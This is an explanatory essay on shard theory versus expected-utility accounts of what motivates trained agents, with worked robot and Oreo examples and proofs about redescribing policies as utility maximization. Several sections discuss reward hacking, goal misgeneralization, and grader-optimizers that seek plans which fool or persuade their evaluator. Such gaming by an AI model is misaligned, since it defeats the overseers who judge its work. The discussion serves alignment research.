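# Shards and Utility Functions as Accounts of What Motivates a Learned Agent

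## What do the two accounts say moves a learned agent?

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot controller, or a language model that uses tools. In the older account of what motivates such an agent, which comes from decision theory, the agent scores every possible outcome on a single scale, its utility function, and picks the action with the highest average score. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that training leaves behind many separate influences on the agent's decisions, each active only in some situations. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described the choice as between an AI that single-mindedly optimizes one consistent utility function and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

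### Policies, histories and reward

An agent receives observations and takes actions. Its *history* is the full sequence of both, up to a given moment or over a whole run. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action for every history it might face. For the agents discussed here, the policy is the whole trained neural network. The definition of a policy doesn't refer to goals, so even a thermostat has one.

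In reinforcement learning the designers also write a reward function, which produces a number after the agent acts. The training algorithm then changes the network so that the computation that preceded a high reward has more influence in similar situations, a change called *reinforcement*. In many setups the agent never observes the reward, which only sets the size and direction of the change to the network's weights. A goal, if the agent has one, is a property of the finished network, so inferring it from the reward function, which is part of the training process, requires an argument.

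The argument is hard to make because different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this by defining a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives when they have exactly the same optimal policies across all the conditions that training covers. Perfect performance in such an environment cannot show which objective the agent learned. In new situations, the agent may then keep its skills but pursue the wrong objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

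In the standard example, from 2022, an agent learned a game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent kept running to the end. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model. The correct answers to its multiple-choice training questions were always at position A, so a reward for choosing A always went to a correct answer, and the model learned to choose by position.

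Mazes allow a more systematic test. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, with +1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. An agent could earn that reward by going for red things, crosses, or any object. They trained 108 agents, 96 of them on two goals in sequence, then put each one in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. Shape tended to carry over more strongly than colour, and the cross shape most of all. Agents trained on a second goal still favoured features of their first, even features that the second lacked. Nobody could have predicted either result from the reward function. The first matches earlier findings about the biases of image-processing networks, and the second depends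 on the order of training.

In a bigger system, more kinds of motivation could produce the same performance in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model. An AI could do as well as possible on that measure if it sought reward for its own sake, if it had an unrelated long-term aim and performed well in training to keep its influence, or if it ran on a patchwork of context-dependent drives.

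However, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a sympathetic but critical outline of shard theory in December 2022, pointed out that the ambiguity should shrink as training grows more varied. Fewer stray features stay perfectly correlated with reward across a wide range of tasks, and an agent that pursues reward directly has an advantage on all of them. Language models, unlike a maze agent, also start reinforcement learning with a concept of reward learned from text. Both factors make reward-seeking more likely but not true by definition, so finding out whether a given agent seeks reward still requires examining that agent.

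### Utility functions

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. An *outcome* may be the final state of the world, the state at each moment, or a whole history, and switching between these without saying so causes a good deal of confusion.

The expected number for an action weights the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds them up:

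$$EU(a) = \sum_j p(s_j)\, u(o_{aj})$$

where $p(s_j)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s_j$ and $o_{aj}$ is the outcome of action $a$ in that state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice whether to spend a year living on a boat. Life on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, life on an unseaworthy one has utility 20, and staying at home has utility 100 either way. At even odds the boat comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the boat wins.

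John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent need not start with numbers like the 200 and the 20. Such numbers can be derived from the agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over outcomes, if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
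- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in its ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it ranks B at least as high as A, then mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both does not reverse that ranking.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value the agent acts as though it were maximizing. The continuity axiom makes it possible to measure utility. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. The values for Amsterdam and Cardiff are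 arbitrary, so utility has no natural zero or unit, much like temperature in everyday use.

An agent is *coherent* if some utility function, over a stated kind of outcome, fits all its choices. The best-known argument for coherence is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with. Suppose someone ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, but strictly prefers A to C. They will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back.

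People are not reliably coherent in this sense, at least over money. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that many people make inconsistently. They prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, which by independence should make no difference. No utility function over sums of money fits both preferences, and many of the people who hold them see nothing to correct.

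### As-if and represented utility

The theorem establishes that a utility function exists, but not what goes on inside the agent. People often use the sentence "it has a utility function" to make either of two different claims.

An *as-if utility* is a utility function that reproduces an agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. A *represented utility* is a score for outcomes that the agent computes internally and uses to choose. For example, a chess engine has a represented utility over positions if it scores the positions its moves would lead to and plays the move with the best score. Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. Thoma calls an interpretation realist if it takes utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, and constructivist if it takes utility to be a convenient way of writing down preferences. On the constructivist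 reading, someone who breaks the axioms has no utilities.

Brown and Young fitted one score per object to each maze agent's choices, so that the gap between two objects' scores gave the odds that the agent would reach one before the other. In about 90% of the object pairs left out of the fit, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. The scores are therefore a good approximation to the weaker notion, an as-if utility over objects. This is surprising because nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. But counting which object an agent reaches first cannot show whether any part of the network stores or compares these scores.

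How demanding the axioms are also depends on which notion of preference is used. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is almost automatically satisfied, because the agent always ends up doing something. But if a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, an agent may have no judgment about some pairs of options, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think rationality does not require it to form one.

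### Shards

Pope and Turner started with human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, summarizes their view that these values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that grow out of reinforcement events. When a friend's smile activates someone's reward circuitry, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this creates an influence that draws the person toward friends. More generally, a *shard* is a computation learned through reinforcement that influences decisions in the situations that activate it.

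Pope and Turner's best-known example is a baby's "juice shard". The taste of sugar triggers hardwired reward circuitry, and the baby's brain strengthens the computations that came just before, such as those that made it reach for the pouch in front of it. After enough repetitions, the baby tends to go for juice in situations like the ones where it got juice before, and the shard has little effect in other situations. As the baby's model of the world develops, the shard comes to be about the juice in the pouch more than about the taste or the reward. They describe active shards metaphorically as "bidding" for plans, meaning that an active juice shard raises the probability of the kinds of plan that have led to juice in the past. The shard need not do any planning itself.

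The term "shard" covers more than "value" does in ordinary speech. Many people have a donut shard, though few would list donuts among their values. A shard also doesn't have to keep leading to reward. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* characterizes shards as, roughly, sets of contextually activated computations that were useful for steering toward reward in the past. If the designers switched to a reward function that never gave any reward, then under some training algorithms the policy would stop changing and the agent would go on behaving as before.

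There is no precise, agreed definition of a shard. Chan found no exact definition, no procedure for identifying the shards in a given network, and no specific account of how their bids combine into an action. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* groups together all the computations that once led to the same type of reinforcement, so everything that helps a robot pick things up belongs to one "pick up object" shard. But it also finds this definition so broad that, for agents trained by plain reinforcement learning, it is hard to derive non-obvious and falsifiable predictions from it. Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake. This lack of precision is a weakness, and it matters whenever someone explains a behaviour by naming a shard after it.

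Chan drew clear contrasts between shard theory and two related views. The rational agent model treats the whole agent as a single chooser, which has one preference ordering over the ways the world might go and searches for the action that best satisfies it. Subagent models divide the agent into several choosers, each with its own utility function, and add some way of combining them. Shards need not be choosers in this sense. A baby's juice shard might be little more than a reflex that activates only when the baby sees a particular kind of bottle. A baby with that shard and another for interacting with adults may turn back and forth between the bottle and an interesting face, which looks irrational to anyone who expects a single preference ordering. Shard theory is stricter than subagent models about where motivations come from, because every shard has to trace back to reinforcement, while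 a subagent can have desires that evolution or a programmer put there directly.

### The robot with the juice and the book

Suppose a household robot has learned by reinforcement to fetch things, and that it can always reach both a carton of juice and a book. Whenever it is in the kitchen, it fetches the juice rather than the book, and whenever it is in the study, it does the opposite.

Someone who sees the robot as a single rational agent will look for one ranking that explains both choices. If the only outcomes are "the robot delivers juice" and "the robot delivers a book", no ranking can explain them, because the robot chooses juice in the kitchen and a book in the study. Including the room in the description of an outcome removes the conflict, and if outcomes are whole histories, every policy fits some utility function. A subagent theorist could posit a juice-maximizer and a book-maximizer,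 with the room determining which prevails. On the shard account, the kitchen activates computations that past rewards for juice have strengthened, the study activates others, and the robot may never compare juice with books on a common scale.

Three questions about the robot remain. Does it have a utility function? If it does, can anyone learn something from that description that they didn't already know from watching the robot in the two rooms? And will it still have a utility function as it keeps learning, since its shards might merge or displace one another?

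## How does an agent driven by shards choose differently from one that scores outcomes?

Being in the kitchen affects what an agent can do and what would happen next, which is the only reason it matters to an agent that scores outcomes. If an agent is driven by shards, being in the kitchen also determines which of its motives have any influence. Most of the differences between the two agents' choices follow from this added effect.

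### One decision, step by step

A scoring agent lists its available plans, such as fetching the juice, fetching the book or staying where it is. It predicts the outcome of each plan, scores those outcomes, and carries out the plan whose outcome scores highest. Moving the agent to another room can change the list of plans or the predictions, but not the score it gives a particular outcome.

In a shard agent, the situation activates certain shards, which push for or against plans, and the agent follows the plan with the strongest combined push. Shards can also push for thoughts. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when a person thinks rudely and pushes their thoughts toward politeness. A new thought becomes part of the situation and can activate other shards, so one decision may go through several rounds before the agent acts.

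Pope thinks that people's values affect both which plans they think of and how they compare those plans. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her. They don't think of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her body from the building. A scoring agent that listed every possible plan would have to consider the explosion and score it low enough to reject it. When Filan asked whether a single shard can both suggest and judge plans, Pope declined to guess because he saw no evidence favoring one answer over another.

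Turner has sketched a possible candy shard made up of a few thousand small rules. One rule makes getting candy a subgoal if the person is hungry, their sugar level is low and candy seems obtainable. Another makes them salivate when they hear the word "candy". Someone who lost the salivation rule would still value candy in the ordinary sense. No part of the shard has to compute how good a future would be in terms of candy, so the shard may not correspond to any number that someone could maximize.

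### The robot with numbers

Suppose the robot's juice shard has a strength of 2 and its book shard a strength of 3. In the kitchen, the juice shard has an activation of 0.9 and the book shard an activation of 0.2. In the study, these activations are the other way round. A simple rule would multiply each shard's strength by its activation and add up the results for each plan:

$$\text{push}(p, c) = \sum_i w_i \, a_i(c) \, d_i(p)$$

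where $w_i$ is the strength of shard $i$, $a_i(c)$ is its activation in situation $c$, and $d_i(p)$ is 1 if the shard favours plan $p$, −1 if it opposes the plan and 0 if it does neither.

| Room | Push for juice | Push for the book | The robot takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | juice |
| Study | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | book |

A robot that gives juice a fixed utility of 2 and the book a fixed utility of 3 takes the book in both rooms.

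The numbers only illustrate the idea, since shard theory has no agreed rule for combining pushes, and other rules would produce different behaviour. Turner at one point compares a shard's influence to the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next word. If the robot's pushes worked like that, it would take the juice in the kitchen only about 77% of the time, and the book in the study about 91%. Choice may work differently in the lamprey, a jawless fish. As the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes it, separate brain regions each push for one behaviour, such as fleeing or mating, and a central structure holds back all but the strongest. Under that rule, unlike under addition, two weak shards that favour the same plan can't combine to beat a strong one.

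Fixed utilities are a special case of the multiplication rule. If both shards had an activation of 1 everywhere, the pushes would be 2 and 3 in every room, and the robot would always take the book. This special case helps answer an objection from Filan. Pope had suggested that choosing food and reflecting on philosophy activate different populations of shards, but Filan, a vegan, turns down meat on menus for reasons unrelated to taste. Pope answered that Filan was unusual, and that a learned preference for symmetry among one's beliefs might extend a moral principle to new cases. A simpler answer is that some shards are active in many situations, and a shard that is as active in a restaurant as in a philosophical discussion will have the same influence in both. But then "contextually activated" is a matter of degree, and predicting a choice from it requires knowing how widely each shard is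 active.

The scoring robot could also be given a separate utility for each item in each room. Suppose it assigns 1.8 to getting juice in the kitchen, 0.6 to getting the book in the kitchen, 0.4 to getting juice in the study and 2.7 to getting the book in the study. It now makes the same choices as the shard robot if it has to stay in the room where it starts, but not if it can move. From the kitchen, the scoring robot compares 1.8 with 2.7 and walks to the study for the book. The shard robot takes the juice, because its book shard is hardly active in the kitchen and reaches a strength of 2.7 only once the robot is in the study.

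However, picturing the study might activate the book shard. If the thought raised the shard's activation to 0.7, the push for the book would be 2.1, and the shard robot would go to the study as well. Nobody has specified how strongly a thought activates a shard compared with seeing the real thing, so shard theory makes no definite prediction here. A utility function that also depended on where the robot started could match the shard robot's choice in either case.

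Some behaviour doesn't fit the multiplication rule. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats ran away from the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, and they immediately went to the sprayer. If past reinforcement had only built up a push away from the sprayer, a lower activation could have weakened that push but not reversed it. Pope and Steven Byrnes, who has written at length about learning in the brain, think the rats had learned to predict where they would taste salt, and hardwired circuitry then attached a positive value to whatever predicted that taste. This looks more like predicting an outcome and scoring it, with a score that depends on the state of the body. So even on Pope's view of the brain, reinforced habits of thought are only part of how an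 animal chooses.

### The hidden Oreo

Filan also mentioned that people sometimes keep Oreos out of sight because they know they would want one if they saw it. Pope thought this example favored the shard account. Someone who assigned a fixed utility to eating Oreos and another to fitness would weigh the two and act on the result. They would have no reason to hide the Oreos from themselves, since that would only deprive them of information.

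A person with fixed utilities never benefits from hiding the Oreo. Suppose they value the pleasure of eating it at 5 and the harm to their fitness at −8, for a total of −3. They will leave the Oreo alone whether or not they can see it, so any effort to hide it is wasted. If the pleasure were worth 10, they would eat the Oreo, and hiding it would only get in the way.

Suppose instead that the person has a snack shard with a strength of 4 and a fitness shard with a strength of 3. When no Oreo is in sight, their activations are 0.1 and 0.9, so the pushes are 0.4 for eating and 2.7 against. When an Oreo is in view, the activations are 0.9 and 0.3, so the pushes are 3.6 for eating and 0.9 against. While the person is planning the day, the fitness shard has most of the influence. The person predicts that they will eat any Oreo left on the desk, so the fitness shard pushes for putting it in a cupboard.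 A simple reflex couldn't produce this behaviour, because the agent has to predict its own choices in a situation it isn't in yet, and the fitness shard has to respond to that prediction.

Turner tells a more detailed story of the same kind. A boy who values working hard arrives at school, where his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will keep activating his game shard and that he will daydream during his maths class. Daydreaming conflicts with what his hard-working shard favours, so that shard pushes against staying with his friends. His planning turns to ways of getting away, and he asks one friend about a maths problem as he starts to walk off. He notices only that he is uncomfortable and wants an excuse to leave. Turner calls the story speculative and wrote it to show that such a mind is possible.

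An early overview by David Udell, *Shard Theory* (2022), claims that the theory accounts for many facts about human psychology that expected-utility maximization alone leaves unexplained. Hiding the Oreo isn't a clear example, because an agent that scores outcomes can do it too, if those outcomes include more than snacks and fitness. Suppose that looking at an Oreo and resisting it lowers the score by 2, and hiding it lowers the score by 1. Leaving the Oreo on the desk and resisting it then totals −2, leaving it there and eating it −3, and hiding it −1. The agent hides it without any change to its utility function. If resisting lowers the score by 4 instead, the totals are −4, −3 and −1. The agent then hides the Oreo when it can and eats it when it can't, just as the shard agent does.

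Economists have long used models like this. In one that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001, self-control lowers a person's utility by an amount that depends on the most tempting option available, so the person may prefer to have fewer options. In some cases this prediction differs from that of shards. For example, an Oreo in an unlocked cupboard is available but out of sight, while one behind locked glass is visible but unavailable. If temptation depends on availability, the Oreo in the cupboard should be more tempting. The visible one should be more tempting if temptation depends on shard activation, because the sight of an Oreo has so often come just before the taste of sugar.

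A modeller could add a separate penalty for seeing an Oreo, and the scoring agent would then match the second pattern too. But the idea of scoring outcomes gives no reason to expect that penalty, while the history of reinforcement does. Pope's case therefore rules out modelling the person with only two fixed utilities, for Oreos and for fitness. Shards have an advantage over richer utility functions because they suggest in advance which cues will matter. A scoring agent could also hide the Oreo because it expects its later self to make a mistake, but then the later self isn't choosing by the same scores, which is close to Pope's argument.

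### Searching for a high grade

In late 2022 Turner argued that the two kinds of agent also differ in what they search for. He called anything that rates plans a "grader", whether it is a person or a part of the agent, and he called an agent that tries to find plans with the highest possible rating a "grader-optimizer". In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, or about working hard itself.

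If the son cares about her evaluation, a plan that tricks her is as good to him as a plan in which he works. The smarter he gets, the more plans he can come up with, and she has to judge all of them correctly. If he cares about working hard, he has no such reason to look for tricks. As Turner put it, values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". The son can predict that fooling himself about how much he works would involve little work, so caring about hard work steers him away from trying.

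Searching for high grades is dangerous partly for a statistical reason. Every grader makes errors, and the plan with the highest grade tends to be one whose grade is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest grade among three plans will be too high by about 0.85 on average, compared with about 3.2 among a thousand plans and 4.9 among a million.

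If errors grew only that slowly, an agent could probably tolerate them. Turner was more worried about plans that get a high grade for reasons unrelated to how good they are. His extreme example is a plan that involves imagining, in detail, a superintelligence that then persuades the grader to approve the plan. An agent that searches all possible plans for the highest grade will find such a plan if it exists, while a person who thinks of three ways to spend the afternoon will almost certainly never come across one.

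Pope made a similar point on AXRP about a language model. Researchers had trained a small classifier on only 200 examples to recognize positive and negative sentiment from the model's internal states. When they adjusted those states to raise the classifier's score, the model wrote in a more positive tone. Pope expects that searching every possible input for the highest score would produce nonsense. He concluded that such scores are tools for shaping behaviour, not utilities. He is equally doubtful about inferring goals from other quantities that a network provably minimizes.

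Pope predicted the nonsense and the experiment did not demonstrate it, though his prediction fits what researchers know about how easily classifiers fail on unusual inputs. But adjusting the internal states raises the same score that the search maximizes, and the two methods differ mainly in how far they go. This suggests that some of what Turner credits to values comes from limiting the search.

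### Is the difference in the values or in the search?

Byrnes made roughly this objection. He thought Turner's real target was a simple grader that never changes and has to rate an enormous range of strange plans. Turner had argued that a candy shard still works after losing a few of its rules, but Byrnes pointed out that the same is true of some graders. A grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and averages their grades would work about as well with a few patterns missing.

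After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their disagreement to his own unclear writing and added a clarification. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he isn't a grader-optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. So on Turner's definition, an agent that scores its options is a grader-optimizer only if its goal is to get a high score.

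The difference can be hard to see, even in the agent's code. Turner wrote a rough program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and accepts a change if the diamond shard rates its predicted consequences more highly. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that this was a completely standard planner. The loop seemed to him to serve only to find plans that the diamond shard rated highly, so he asked why the agent didn't count as a grader-optimizer.

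Turner had two answers. First, he compared the process to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which makes many small changes that each reduce the network's error. Accepting small improvements to a plan isn't the same as picking the plan with the highest possible grade, just as gradient descent doesn't pick the network with the lowest possible error. Second, two agents with the same loop could consider very different plans, because the five changes depend on what training rewarded. An agent rewarded for high grades would have learned to suggest plans about the grader, such as studying how it works, while an agent rewarded for getting diamonds would have learned to suggest plans about diamonds.

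The second answer is better because it gives a reason an agent might never consider the plans that would fool it. It also fits Pope's view that values affect which plans come to mind. But Turner admitted that he had no general definition to separate the two kinds of agent and was relying on examples. Shah added that if the difference comes from what training rewarded, the argument has to include what happens in training. Turner's comparison had mostly assumed that the right values were already in place.

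### What if the agent learns the wrong values?

Shah saw this as the central problem. Suppose that during training, people mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the agent for producing it. The agent may acquire a shard that favours pictures of diamonds, which will then direct its planning. The mother who wants her son to value working hard might get a son who values challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. In both cases strong planning serves a goal that nobody intended, even though neither agent is trying to trick a grader. Shah also didn't think that considering only two or three plans would make an agent safe, because its safety depends on how it comes up with them.

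In Byrnes's view, Turner's account seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. Suppose that a programmer wants diamonds and the AI values diamonds, but their concepts of a diamond differ. The AI may find something that fits its own concept but not the programmer's. It would see this as a clever new way to make diamonds, while the programmer would see it as exploiting a loophole.

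Turner replied that having different values is not the same as searching for errors. If a child likes mocha and a parent likes latte, the child isn't looking for flaws in the parent's taste. An AI that values paperclips could still be a disaster for people, but it would harm them by taking control of resources they need. He also argued that values don't have to be exactly right. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. A shard that activates only when the agent sees a particular QR code would hardly ever affect what the agent does.

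These replies work for shards that are incomplete, slightly off or rarely active, but they do little about a shard for pictures of diamonds that is active whenever the agent makes plans. Shah drew this distinction. He worried that training would reward the wrong thing and produce a value for it, not that a value would collapse if one of its rules went missing.

Another participant in the discussion argued for Turner's side by comparing what has to go right in each case. To get an agent that values diamonds, people need to succeed at giving it that value. If they instead want an agent that seeks high grades, they need to succeed at giving it that aim and also need a grader it can't fool. That extra requirement seems to favour the first approach.

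Shah accepted that the argument was reasonable but doubted that the problems were separate. He argued that to give an agent the right values, people have to recognize which of its plans and thoughts deserve reward, and anyone who could do this accurately would already have a good grader. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that judgments that are 80% right might be enough to instil a value, while a grader might need to be 99% reliable to withstand an intensive search.

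An agent that isn't yet looking for loopholes will run into a trainer's mistakes only by accident, while a grader-optimizer looks for them on purpose. If most of an agent's values form before it starts looking for loopholes, Turner's approach has a real advantage. The advantage is much smaller if the agent can already work out what its trainers will approve, because then they face a determined search too. By the end of the exchange, Shah and the other participant agreed that neither design was obviously better. The other participant still thought instilling values was more promising, while Shah leaned towards grading, partly because people don't know exactly what they want. A grader can revise its judgment about whether diamonds or sapphires are better, but an agent that already values diamonds may not.

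Shah also gave an example in which even a correctly trained agent has trouble with its own values. An AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them, but the process leaves some impurities, and the AI has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds. It wants to be efficient, so it has a reason to stretch the concept and must take care not to stretch it too far. Shah saw little difference between this and an agent that guards against errors in its grader. Turner answered that the diamond agent may come across an error but wants to avoid it, because a plan based on the error would lead to fewer diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer wants to find errors.

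With several shards, though, one may benefit from another's mistakes. Turner imagined a shard for luxury goods that pushes for buying a golden laptop. The plan gets more support if the agent thinks of it as stimulating the economy, since this activates a shard for helping people. He noted that people usually call this motivated reasoning when humans do it. The search for a misleading plan happens inside the agent and serves one of its own values. Turner expected the problem to disappear once an agent was smart enough for its shards to reach an agreement, but such an agreement might itself amount to a single score that the agent tries to maximize.

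## Can every collection of shards be redescribed as maximizing a utility function?

If an agent's shards always produce the same action after the same history, the agent maximizes some utility function over histories, even if the shards conflict. If the utility function can depend only on a narrower kind of outcome, such as the final state of the world, then only some collections of shards can be described as maximizing such a function.

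The proof uses only the policy that the shards jointly produce. Whatever rule combines their influences, the agent takes some action after every history. This also holds for an agent that is still learning, as long as its history includes everything its training responds to, because that history then determines which shards the agent has at that point and how strong they are.

### Shah's construction

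Shah gave the best-known version of the proof in 2018, in reply to the argument that any very intelligent agent will look like a maximizer of expected utility. Let $h$ be the history up to the moment when the agent acts, and let $a$ be an action. Define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and let the utility of a run be the sum of these numbers over its steps.

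Suppose that every run lasts ten steps. The agent's own policy earns 1 at each step, for a total of 10. No policy can earn more, because no step is worth more than 1, and a run with one different action earns at most 9. The agent's policy is also optimal from the middle of a run. If someone else chooses the first two actions, and the agent wouldn't have taken either, the remaining eight steps are worth at most 8, and the only way to earn all 8 is to follow the agent's policy from then on.

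Chance makes no difference, since the policy earns 10 whatever the agent observes. The agent therefore maximizes this utility function in every such environment, regardless of its beliefs about the environment. For the robot with the juice and the book, the function gives 1 to taking the juice in the kitchen, 1 to taking the book in the study, and 0 to anything else. We can write this function without knowing the strengths or activations of the robot's shards. Whether a utility function made this way can explain anything is a separate question.

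Jan Leike and colleagues had already used a similar idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They imagined the set of all histories in which an agent behaves as its users want, and a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in that set. If good behaviour is possible, some reward function therefore makes it optimal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, noting that a utility function that ranks an agent's observed history above every other will always fit.

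### When the agent can end the run

A co-author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* pointed out to Shah that his version can fail if an action can end the run. For example, a robot's policy might be to switch itself off at the first step. A policy covers every history, so it must also specify what the robot would do if it somehow stayed on, which might be to wander around the house forever.

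If this robot follows its policy, it earns 1 and the run ends. If it wanders at the first step instead, it earns 0 for that step. The policy prescribes wandering from the second step on, so the robot then earns 1 for each step it wanders and has 2 after three steps. The utility function that was supposed to describe the robot therefore gives a different policy a higher score.

Shah replied that he had assumed runs never end. A modeller can arrange this by treating a switched-off robot as "doing nothing" at every later step and giving it 1 each time. Both totals are then infinite, but the obedient robot is 1 ahead after any given number of steps. Two other fixes work even if runs end.

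One repair is to score only whole histories. A history gets 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The robot that switches itself off gets 1, and a robot that wanders even once gets 0, however long it goes on. For any deterministic policy, following it from the start guarantees a score of 1, and any policy with some chance of acting differently scores less than 1 on average. But once someone has pushed the robot off its policy, every continuation scores 0, so wandering, sitting still and starting a fire are all equally good.

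The other repair keeps Shah's numbers but makes each step worth less than the one before. Choose a factor $\delta$ between 0 and ½, and let the utility of a run be

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^{t}\, U(h_t,a_t),$$

where the sum stops if the run does. After every history, the agent's policy is now the only best way to go on. To prove this, take any history and any rival policy, and find the first step from then on at which the rival acts differently. Up to that step the two have earned the same amount. Count everything from there on in units of what that step is worth. The agent's policy earns 1 at that step and can't earn less than 0 afterwards. The rival earns 0 at that step, and afterwards it earns at most

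$$\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}<1.$$

The rival loses 1 by deviating once and regains less than 1, so its total is lower. In an uncertain environment, the rival may deviate in only some courses of events. It does worse in those and equally well in the rest, so its average is lower if there is any chance that it deviates.

With $\delta = 0.4$, the robot that should switch itself off earns 1 by doing so and could earn at most 0.67 by wandering for ever. Switching off earns more only when $\delta$ is below one half. At exactly one half, wandering for ever would also earn 1, and at 0.9 it would earn 9.

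### Agents that randomize

So far the agent has always done the same thing after the same history. The robot that converts its pushes into probabilities doesn't, since it takes the juice in the kitchen only about 77% of the time. A utility function over histories can make a policy like this tie for best, but can never make it the only best policy.

Suppose taking the juice has expected utility $x$ and taking the book has expected utility $y$. The robot's mixture is worth $0.77x + 0.23y$. If $x$ and $y$ differ, always taking the option with the higher expected utility is better than the mixture. If they are equal, the mixture is optimal, but so are always taking the juice and tossing a fair coin. The same reasoning applies after any history and with any number of actions, because an average can't be larger than its largest term. *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial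 observation* (2026) uses this argument to show that an optimal controller of a physical system never needs to randomize. Textbook treatments, such as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), state the general result that if an optimal policy exists, some deterministic policy is optimal too.

A utility function that gives 1 to both items and 0 to everything else therefore makes the 77% robot optimal, but it doesn't specify the 77%. This matters only if the robot's choices are truly random. Most software generates random-looking numbers by applying a formula to a starting value. If the history includes that value, the policy is deterministic and the earlier proof applies.

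Some goals make randomizing the only best option, but they aren't utility functions over histories. One kind adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choice is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the policies that maximize reward plus such a bonus, which are random by design. In the kitchen, the robot's pushes were 1.8 for juice and 0.6 for the book. If these are rewards and the entropy of the choice is given equal weight, the best policy is to take the juice 77% of the time, which scores about 2.06, compared with 1.8 for always taking it. A utility function over histories can't include this bonus, because entropy is a property of the robot's choice probabilities and not of any single history.

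Limits on averages have the same effect. Suppose a robot will make one trip. On the fast route it delivers two cartons and breaks a glass, while on the slow route it delivers one carton and breaks nothing. Its owner wants as many cartons as possible, but will accept an average of at most half a broken glass per trip. Choosing the route by a fair coin toss just meets this limit and delivers 1.5 cartons on average, and no other option within the limit delivers as many.

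This owner's preferences violate the independence axiom. The owner ranks the slow route above the fast one, which breaks too much. But if each route has only a 50% chance of being taken and the robot otherwise stays at home, the fast route stays within the limit and delivers twice as much as the slow one, so the owner prefers it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that goals with such constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

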